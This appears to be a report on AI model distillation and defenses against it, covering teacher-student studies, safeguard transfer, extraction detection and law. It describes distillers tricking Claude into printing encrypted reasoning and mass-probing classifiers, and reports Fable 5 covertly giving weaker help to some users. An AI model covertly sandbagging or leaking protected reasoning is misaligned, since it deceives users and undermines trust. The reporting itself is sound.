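R1 scored 79.8% and 75% on the two AIME contests, so reinforcement learning closed about 60% of the remaining gap between the student and its teacher. It also made differences in the imitation data matter less. On AIME 2024, a student trained on the largest collection began 6.6 points ahead of one trained on a smaller collection, but led by 1.6 points after reinforcement learning.

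This supports the view that rivals' outputs mainly supply a starting point. But all these student models had that starting point, so the experiment doesn't show how the same model would have done without R1's answers.

The strongest available model is often not the best teacher. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned five base models on each set of traces. These are some of the average scores on four mathematics tests:

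| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Llama-3.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 27.1 |

The choice of base model mattered far more than the choice of teacher. A teacher with 4 billion parameters did about as well as R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was a strong model but a poor teacher for all five students, perhaps because its reasoning was unlike theirs. If Claude's reasoning is similarly unlike that of Qwen or Kimi, their developers may gain less from training on it than Claude's ability would suggest. A company with millions of traces and much larger models might overcome this problem, but the study tested neither.

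Yang and colleagues also found a way to predict which traces will suit a student. For each token they look up its rank in the student's list of likely next tokens, and its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. They divide the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals, and lower is better. For a single token:

- A token with a probability of 90% at the top of the list gives 1/0.105, or 9.5. The student already knows what to write.
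- A token with a probability of 0.1% in fiftieth place gives 50/6.9, or 7.2. It is too strange to learn from easily.
- A token with a probability of 10% in second place gives 2/2.3, or 0.9. The student wouldn't usually have chosen it but can see why it fits.

The correlation between this measure and the students' scores after training averaged 0.86. Calculating the measure requires only the teacher's text and the student's probabilities, so a follower could use it on traces obtained through an API.

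*OpenThoughts* reached a similar conclusion about teacher models. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, usually fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and changing one thing at a time. Training on answers from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave better results than training on R1's, although QwQ-32B itself scored lower on the tests. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question improved results considerably, but removing wrong answers made no significant difference.

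They then trained a final model on 1.2 million examples and tested it on four benchmarks they had set aside during the experiments. It scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, where DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 38.0%, and 42.7% on another mathematics contest, where DeepSeek's scored 25.0%. It also did much better on newer programming problems. It did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, scoring 10.2% against 12.4%. The skill carried over to new problems of a similar kind, but not to this test of knowledge.

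Some of the reported gains depend on who ran the test. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's student model at 33.2% on GPQA, which gave their own model a lead of 20.5 points. The lead would be 4.6 points using DeepSeek's published figure of 49.1%.

All these teachers had open weights. *The Distillation Game* (2026) used closed American models to teach Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and tested it on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and the competition problems of MATH:

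| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The gain on word problems is very large, but the model scored below 1% before training, which suggests that it could hardly present an answer in the expected form. On the harder problems, training on the traces raised scores by one to five points over training on the final answers alone. A weak student model can learn easy procedures from a frontier model this way, but not much competition mathematics.

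A student can surpass its teacher if it has enough capacity. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a program that called a model many times to solve each problem. A student with 4 billion parameters surpassed the teacher, but one with 1.7 billion never matched it, no matter how many traces it was trained on or for how long. The leading Chinese developers train very large models, so lack of capacity is unlikely to hold them back.

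Researchers disagree about how much imitation a model should have before reinforcement learning. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) found that imitation gave small models new correct ways of solving problems, while reinforcement learning mostly removed wrong ones. That suggests a model can learn methods from a teacher that it might not find through practice alone. But *SPEAR* (2026) varied the share of its data used for imitation and got the best final results with about 30%. Larger shares gave worse results, probably because the student then explored less. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), more than 20 steps of ordinary fine-tuning substantially reduced what a 24-billion-parameter model later gained from reinforcement learning, though the fine-tuning data was general rather than chosen to teach reasoning.

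A model that scores higher after imitation can end up worse after further training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating a few examples many times gave better scores at first than training once on varied examples, but worse scores after reinforcement learning. The benefit of imitation may also shrink as base models improve. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that prior imitation added less than one percentage point for the stronger model. If the same is true of much larger models, the companies nearest the frontier gain least from this use of a rival's outputs.

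### The case that it matters more

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that distillation had produced "significant uplift" in agentic tasks, coding and reasoning in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had taken. It also found that a student model could gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to nearly every task depending on general reasoning, so a model that learns to reason better also improves at many other tasks.

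That is plausible. The small models in *OpenThoughts* improved on tests their developers had set aside, and a habit of checking one's work could help in biology as well as in mathematics. Anthropic also has full access to a frontier teacher and strong students of its own, which outside researchers lack. But it published no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how large a "significant" improvement is. It also did not say how large the students were, how good they were beforehand, how many exchanges they needed, or whether they had reinforcement learning afterwards.

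The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but their summary doesn't include a figure for either effect. The White House had been more guarded in an April memo to federal agencies. It also accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, but acknowledged that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026).

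In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first on Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that Chinese companies "might actually just be really good at developing models". According to The Decoder, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis credited a small, very talented team whose research on reinforcement learning, architecture and data made up for much of its shortage of compute. K3's ranking does not rule out distillation, since a model trained on another's outputs can surpass the original. But K3 does show that Moonshot can do a great deal that training on rivals' answers cannot replace, such as pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

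### What the two sides disagree about

Neither side thinks that a rival's outputs are worthless, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they replace pretraining. Much of the dispute comes from measuring the benefit against different alternatives. Let S(rival) be a model's score after training on a rival's outputs, S(none) its score without any such data, and S(other) its score with the best data the developer could have got elsewhere. Anthropic's finding seems to be about

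S(rival) − S(none),

and this can be large. What a follower would lose if the leaders cut it off completely is

S(rival) − S(other),

which may be small even when the first difference is large. In mathematics there are many substitutes, including open-weight models such as QwQ-32B that teach better than stronger ones. For agentic coding in early 2026, by Lambert's account, nothing quite matched Claude.

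Human experts are another substitute for rivals' outputs. American companies pay data suppliers such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for examples that engineers and other professionals write or check. After visits to most of the leading Chinese developers, the newsletter Interconnected (separate from Interconnects) reported in June 2026 that China has no comparable industry. One team had tried local suppliers and found their data poor. Interconnected concluded that Chinese companies distill mainly to get data quickly, and that losing access to rivals' models would set them back temporarily while a domestic data industry grew. It expected independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to suffer most, because Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance have data from their other businesses.

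Anthropic's later accusations don't fit this last point well. It says Alibaba ran the largest campaign it has reported, and that Xiaomi ran one too. Either their own data was not a good substitute for Claude's answers, or Claude was cheap enough that they used it anyway, so heavy use does not by itself show that they valued the answers highly.

The two sides also judge the effect against different timescales. Lambert doubts that distillation's effect on Chinese models' lag behind American ones would be easy to measure. If cutting off distillation delayed a Chinese model by two months, the effect would seem large to people who regard the lag as four to six months and strategically vital, but small to people who ask whether China could build such models at all.

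### Whether safety training carries over

Anthropic says the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude do not transfer to a model distilled from it. A distilled model learns by imitating Claude's answers, so it can't learn safeguards that aren't part of those answers, such as the separate classifiers Anthropic runs to block dangerous requests and its bans on abusive accounts.

Claude's tendency to refuse harmful requests could, in principle, transfer to models trained on its outputs. In the 2023 False Promise study, models trained on general ChatGPT conversations picked up much of its tendency to avoid toxic text. But developers that collect coding sessions and reasoning traces get few refusals, and can delete the ones they get. Models trained on this data may become better at planning and solving problems without any examples of when to refuse.

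A student can also pick up traits that are not obvious in the text. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) tests this by giving a teacher a trait, having it write examples unrelated to that trait, and checking students for the trait in another subject. The paper compares each student with one whose teacher lacked the trait. Such traits can become easier to detect in students as the amount of training data grows. Some of Claude's caution might therefore reach a model trained on millions of its coding answers, but nobody has published a test of this on the Chinese models.

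A developer that owns the student's weights can remove the caution anyway. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House memo said distillation lets foreign companies deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models. The original company's rules about who may use a model, and for what, don't bind the student either. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes researchers from a Chinese military unit who trained smaller models to summarize computer code, using outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They found no significant difference in quality. Because of publication delays, the research Cheung reviewed mostly concerns American models from 2023 and 2024. He calls the role of distillation in Chinese AI "not decisive", but warns that distilled models may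 lack the originals' guardrails.

In US government tests, DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than comparable American ones, as one would expect if training on a rival's outputs doesn't transfer the rival's safeguards. But a developer that trained only on its own data would also have to do its own safety training, so the weakness may only show that DeepSeek did less safety training.

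## How companies protect their models and methods, 2025 to 2026

A company that sells access to its model can try to distinguish distillers from honest customers, though both send similar requests and want good answers. It can also give everyone answers that are less useful as training data, or keep its best models and findings to itself. Anthropic has described its defenses in the most detail, so most of the public evidence concerns Claude.

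### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it can enforce that rule only if it knows who is buying. In February 2026 it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, because these were the routes that fraudsters used most often to get accounts. By September, it could also demand proof of identity from any account that seemed to be reselling access or operating from China, Russia or Iran, and it banned accounts that didn't provide it. Honest customers who trigger the check have to hand over identity documents, and academics in those countries can't buy access.

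Banning accounts achieves little if the distiller has more of them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the requests quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them so it can act against all of them together.

The faster a company bans accounts, the more of them a rival needs to collect the same number of exchanges. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts each made roughly 860 exchanges a day. If every account had lasted only two hours, each would have made about 70, and Alibaba would have needed some 42,000 new accounts a day to keep up the same rate. By October Anthropic was sometimes banning accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. But at the same rate, a single account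 that escapes notice for a week collects as many exchanges as 84 accounts that last two hours each.

### Recognizing collection

Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs trained to separate suspicious requests from harmless ones. Some detect the repetitive patterns of a data-collection campaign, and others detect attempts to make Claude write out its hidden reasoning. Anthropic strengthened them when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By October, a two-stage version covered Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the recent Opus and Fable models.

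Anthropic says its classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Even at that rate, many blocked requests could be legitimate, because distillers send only a small share of all requests. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are extraction attempts and the classifier catches 99% of them. It would block 990 requests from distillers and up to 999 legitimate ones, so about half the blocked requests could come from innocent customers. Most of these customers would probably be developers whose work looks suspicious, such as those who ask Claude to explain its steps in detail.

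Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since September 24, some of these customers have also had to pay for requests that Anthropic blocked before Claude answered. The charge is meant to discourage distillers from searching for gaps in the defenses. One developer had sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way of extracting its reasoning. Anthropic stopped the vast majority, but the developer used the few successful methods in a larger campaign. Charging for blocked requests makes such a search more expensive, but a company that trains large models could still afford it.

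A distiller that one company blocks can turn to another. Anthropic therefore shares technical signs of distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. But if one company mistakenly suspects an honest customer, others could become suspicious of that customer too.

One company's defenses are not enough, because rivals can turn to other models. Zhipu AI tried to collect Fable 5's answers to hacking problems, but Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government center later rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. The other models' answers may not be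 the reason, but Fable's safeguards didn't stop Zhipu from building such a model.

### Hiding and locking the reasoning

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from the start. Google at first showed users the reasoning traces of its Gemini models but quickly hid them, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Some prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini's traces. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions, for example, had fine-tuned their s1 model on 1,000 of them.

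Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning. The API also returns the full reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue its reasoning. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by changing the conversation around the block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes two safeguards against this. The API now checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if they have changed. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so a distiller whose account is banned can't easily reuse its blocks from a new account.

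The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts opened since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts.

Honest developers have had to rewrite software. Many programs that run Claude on long tasks shorten the earlier part of a conversation to save space, or add and remove tools during the task, and the check blocks both. Developers can have the API discard the affected blocks instead, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use far more tokens. Anthropic has built replacements for the most common of these edits. Developers who leave the conversation unchanged get faster and cheaper answers, because the API can reuse more of its previous work.

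Hiding a model's reasoning protects only part of what trailing developers want. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI used Claude to grade answers, and SenseTime used it to write training software, neither of which requires seeing Claude's reasoning. Rivals can also still copy the final answers and the code. Ordinary users lose a way to check an answer, because a summary of the reasoning may leave out the step where the model went wrong.

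### Answers that teach the student badly

A company could also alter its model's answers so that they remain useful to readers but become poor training data. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed in 2025.

Suppose that a student model has parameters θ and gives the next token x the probability q_θ(x). Training on x moves the parameters a small step in the direction ∇log q_θ(x). If ℓ(θ) is the student's loss on some task the owner wants to protect, that step changes the loss by an amount proportional to

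Δ(x) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log q_θ(x).

A positive Δ(x) means that training on this token makes the student worse at the task. The teacher would normally choose x with probability p(x). With antidistillation sampling, it chooses x with a probability proportional to

p(x) exp(λ Δ(x)),

where λ sets how strongly the method favors harmful tokens.

The owner can't see a rival's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It also avoids calculating gradients for every token by using the approximation

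Δ(x) ≈ [log q_θ′(x) − log q_θ(x)] / ε, where θ′ = θ + ε∇ℓ(θ).

The model with parameters θ′ is a copy of the proxy, altered to be slightly worse at the task. Tokens that this copy rates as more probable than the proxy does are the ones that make poor training data. The owner only has to run two small models alongside the large one.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a teacher model is partway through a calculation and could continue with "so", "thus", or a wrong number.

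| Next token | Δ | Normal probability (λ = 0) | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0 | 60% | 34% | 13% |
| "thus" | 1 | 38% | 58% | 62% |
| a wrong number | 2 | 2% | 8% | 24% |

Replacing "so" with "thus" does the reader no harm. But the same pressure makes the wrong number four times as likely at λ = 1 and twelve times as likely at λ = 2, and everyone who uses the model gets those errors.

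In tests on school-level word problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Few customers would pay for a teacher model that had become so much less accurate. Libon and colleagues found that even this result overstates the protection, because the original test assumed a distiller who didn't adapt, and modest adaptation recovered most of the student's lost accuracy. *The Distillation Game* came to a similar conclusion. These experiments used small models (the teacher had only 7 billion parameters), so they don't show how the method would work on a frontier model.

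Other researchers have tried fine-tuning the teacher model so that its answers are less useful for training a student, or rewriting its reasoning after it is generated. Anthropic has used a simpler method, revealed in March 2026 when the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, leaked. The company was adding descriptions of made-up tools to some sessions without telling users. A student trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist, though such decoys lose much of their value once people know about them.

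Watermarks don't spoil the data, but they can help to prove who used it. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favors the "green" half. In ordinary text about half the tokens are green. If G of T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

With 560 green tokens out of 1,000, z is 3.8, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. A student that trains on such text picks up a weaker preference for green tokens. If 51% of its tokens are green, z is only 0.6 for 1,000 tokens but 6.3 for 100,000, so the owner can detect a faint trace by collecting enough of the student's text. Tom Sander and colleagues, mostly at Meta, showed in 2024 that they could detect training on watermarked text with high confidence even when only 5% of the training data was watermarked. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*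 (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy student to choose the watermarked tokens that a real student would absorb most strongly.

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from collecting a model's answers, and rewording the answers can weaken the watermark. It also can't show how the text reached the student model. DeepSeek's V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages that contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so a watermark in those answers could have shown up in V3-Base even if nobody had collected them deliberately. Anthropic cited network addresses, account data and similar evidence when it explained why it blamed particular Chinese developers.

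### The claim of a 90 to 99% fall

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence suggesting that its defenses had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99% in "recent months" (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Most of the measures date from June to late September, so the comparison is probably with the first half of the year.

The figure covers only reasoning, not all use of Claude by rivals. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. By this measure, the safeguards would count as successful against a developer that now used Claude only for grading or programming.

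Anthropic made the measurement itself, on its own platform, and can count only the extraction it detects. If distillers used to take 100 units of reasoning, of which Anthropic noticed 80, and now take 30, of which it notices 2, the measured fall would be 97.5%, but the real one would be 70%. Still, measures that directly block known methods of extraction probably have a large effect, at least at first. Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the defenses will hold, according to Clubic, and KultureGeek adds that Anthropic has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat them.

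As KultureGeek also points out, the fall doesn't show that distillers have given up or aren't using other companies' models. Zhipu AI had already switched once, and SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors instead of collecting its own. Resold transcripts probably became less valuable too, since customers' conversations now contain Claude's reasoning only as summaries and encrypted blocks, but they still include its answers and code. Anthropic's figure doesn't measure how much of the collection moved elsewhere, because its logs don't include transcript purchases or requests to other companies.

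Even a 99% fall could leave a large developer with plenty of data. One percent of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July is 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. This comparison overstates how much useful data would remain, because many of those exchanges would be of little use for training. Still, extra data brings diminishing returns, so losing 99% of it would probably reduce the benefit to a follower by much less than 99%. The loss would hurt a small developer more than one that had already saved months of data.

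Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue by turning away trillions of paid tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. The lost revenue is small for a company that investors valued at $965 billion in June.

### How Claude Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help

Classifiers and hidden reasoning do little to stop a rival from using a model as a programmer. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it tried to restrict that use as well. It described its method on one page of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a company reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage at length the next day.

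Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 give less effective help with developing frontier models, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips, without telling users when this happened. The company might alter the user's prompt, add a "steering vector" (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or apply a small amount of extra training. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic said it was doing this because recent models can speed up their own development and because its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

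Many researchers were angry, in large part because of the secrecy. A customer who gets a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who gets weakened advice without knowing it may spend a week on a bad design, or conclude from a failed experiment that a good idea doesn't work. Because nobody outside Anthropic could tell which answers it had weakened, users had reason to doubt them all.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to who would benefit from Anthropic's rule. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that if the aim was to slow down AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That would work only until a follower caught up with the leader and began advancing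 the frontier itself. But Howard was right that the rule let Anthropic use Fable for its own research while limiting everyone else's, which tends to lengthen followers' lag.

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would now send flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user each time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be aimed more narrowly and had let the company release Fable sooner. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, though Willison would have liked the company to drop it. The company defended the restriction on national security grounds, saying that Claude should not help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

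### Publishing later

Companies can also withhold what they know. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now. Other companies publish little about how they train their best models. In November 2026 Anthropic had evidence about its pace of research removed from an assessment by the outside evaluator METR because the evidence might help other developers.

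A six-month embargo delays followers from learning of a method by at most six months. The delay is shorter if a rival hires someone who knows the method or works it out independently, as Anthropic reportedly did with OpenAI's reasoning method. An embargo probably works better for details that rivals can't learn from a product, such as failed experiments. It also makes the company somewhat less appealing to researchers, whose careers outside it depend on published work.

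### Keeping the model itself back

Outsiders can't query a model that has no public API, however many false accounts they control. Anthropic reported in September that all the campaigns it had found since February targeted its generally available models, and that it had seen no attempts on Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected customers. When a company has a short list of known customers, false identities are much harder to use and an unusual volume of requests is easy to spot, but each customer's records are another place transcripts could leak from.

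Followers can still benefit from an unreleased model. Anthropic's staff have used the unreleased "Model 2" to generate data. If some of that data goes into training a public Claude model, a follower that trains on the public model's answers gains a little of Model 2's ability. Employees can also take what they know about Model 2 to a rival, and anyone who stole its weights could run it without API access.

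A company that holds back its best model loses the extra profit the model would have brought in. If that profit were $500 million a month, a four-month delay would cost $2 billion. The loss is smaller if the company is short of chips, since it can use the chips that would have served customers to run experiments instead. Followers' progress also limits how long a leader can wait. If a follower is ten months behind a leader's best internal model, and the leader waits a year to release anything that good, the follower will have the better public model for the last two months, giving customers good reason to switch.

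A company that keeps a model internal also gives up outside scrutiny. Its own staff have to find the faults that millions of users and independent researchers would otherwise report. Anthropic changed Fable's hidden restriction because it had described the restriction in a public document and outsiders objected within a day. The same restriction on an internal model might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

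Keeping models private could help or hurt recruitment. Some researchers want the public to use and admire what they build and may leave if it stays hidden, while others may join because they can work with better models than they could use anywhere else.

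## Contracts, courts and governments, 2023 to 2026

When technical defenses fail, a company can still try to punish rivals for training on its model's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, and they have closed many accounts for breaking this rule. But no published court decision appears to have enforced the rule, and the US government has so far threatened Chinese developers accused of such training more than it has penalized them.

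### What the terms forbid, and whom they bind

OpenAI's terms already contained the ban when Stanford's researchers made Alpaca in March 2023. In 2025 the three companies' versions differed somewhat:

| Company | What customers may not do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. Business customers may still train classifiers for their own use and fine-tune OpenAI's models through its service. |
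| Anthropic | Use its services to build a competing product or service, including by training a competing model. |
| Google (Gemini API) | Use the service to develop competing models, or try to extract or replicate the model behind it. |

Anthropic's version is the broadest because it covers competing products as well as models. Taken literally, it could prohibit a start-up from running a coding tool on Claude if the tool competes with Claude Code, although Anthropic sells to many such companies. All three versions probably cover more than training on a model's answers, because a developer that has Claude grade its own model's attempts or write its training software is also using Claude to build a competitor.

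A contract binds only those who agree to it. SenseTime bought its transcripts from data vendors, so it may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those conversations. A proxy service's customers may likewise have an agreement only with the proxy. A developer could sue such a buyer for inducing someone else to break a contract, but it would have to prove that the buyer knew about the contract and intended to cause the breach.

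The companies also accept different customers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* explains that Google allows use in Hong Kong and Singapore under policies that ban distillation, while OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies outside China and Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had both supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Those subsidiaries presumably accepted the terms, and a court in Singapore could make them pay, so they would be easier to sue than their parent companies. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

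American companies break the ban on distillation too. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent. He added that AI companies generally distill one another. A defendant could use that testimony to argue that nobody in the industry takes the ban very seriously.

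### Breach of contract and copyright

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, because the terms explicitly forbid the conduct. But the developer would normally have to prove how much money it lost. If a follower's new model took $50 million a year in sales from Anthropic, Anthropic could recover only the part it lost because the follower had trained on Claude's answers, and nobody has published a way to measure that part.

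Federal copyright law may also block a developer's claim that a rival broke its terms by copying its model's answers, because it overrides state-law claims that amount to a right to control copying. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius on this ground. Genius said that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms, but Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. An AI developer probably doesn't own the copyright in its model's answers either. But in 1996 a court in Chicago let a publisher enforce a license on a disc of telephone listings that copyright did not protect, so the result might depend on where the developer sued.

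A defendant could also challenge the ban itself. California's law against noncompetes covers contracts between businesses, though for those contracts courts consider whether the restriction harms competition more than it helps. A small developer that OpenAI had cut off would have a better argument than a company that had used stolen payment cards.

Suing for copyright infringement looks hopeless in the United States. A machine can't be an author under American law, and its text is protected only if a person contributed enough to it. The leading companies' terms also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the output. Chinese law might favor the distiller. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man was the author of an image he had generated with an AI model, because he had chosen the prompts and settings. By that reasoning, the person who wrote the questions for Claude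 might own the answers.

Sokhansanj opposes creating a new copyright in AI outputs, because it would let AI companies control what people do with text that the companies did not write. He also rules out patents, since collecting a model's answers does not copy a patented method.

### Trade secrets and false accounts

Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from Claude, so Anthropic would struggle to argue that they are secret. The best precedent for an AI developer is *Compulife v. Newman*, a dispute over life-insurance quotes. Anyone could request a quote from Compulife's service, but a competitor used a program to collect them in bulk. A federal appeals court allowed the trade-secret claim to proceed, reasoning that taking enough public quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them. Sokhansanj doubts that this reasoning extends to distillation, because Compulife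 had an actual database and also accused its competitor of copying its code.

He wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Evidence emerged in September, when Anthropic described how distillers had got Claude to print its reasoning. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that OpenAI had also disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Developers hide and encrypt these reasoning traces, which helps show that they tried to keep them secret.

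Federal law lets competitors discover a trade secret by reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made, but not by misrepresentation. A court would have to decide whether a distiller that used a false name had reverse engineered the product or obtained the secret by misrepresentation. In one recent lawsuit, a company claimed that a rival had stolen trade secrets by jailbreaking its model, but the case settled before the court ruled on that claim.

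The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is a better fit for false accounts. It punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license-plate database for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database and his improper purpose did not change that. Similarly, a customer with a genuine account who uses it to train a rival model has probably broken a contract but not the hacking law.

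A distiller that returns after a ban is in a weaker legal position. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California held that the company Power Ventures had broken the law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which another appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to access protected records. If Anthropic can prove that the same people were behind both the pre-ban and post-ban pools of accounts it attributed to Alibaba, this is probably its strongest case.

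Winning in court would achieve little if the defendants stayed in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments. Prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies in 2014, and none has stood trial. An indictment can still stop a researcher from traveling to conferences or taking a job abroad. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in many countries, has much more property within reach of foreign courts than DeepSeek.

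### What Washington has done

Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a White House memo on foreign distillation on April 23, 2026. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memo promised that the government would give American AI companies information about foreign campaigns, help them coordinate their defenses, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign companies accountable. The last promise does not commit the government to any particular penalty.

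Governments can usefully help companies to coordinate. Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing only limited information about distillers because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to tell one another. American agencies settled a similar worry about sharing cybersecurity information in 2014 by stating publicly that antitrust law was no obstacle, and Congress wrote that into law the next year. Just Security and Sokhansanj, who disagree about much else, both want the same done for distillation.

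The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organizations that collect American models' outputs without permission, and the proxy services that help them. The government would publish their names, and officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Anyone selling American technology to a listed company needs a license. The president could also freeze their property in the United States.

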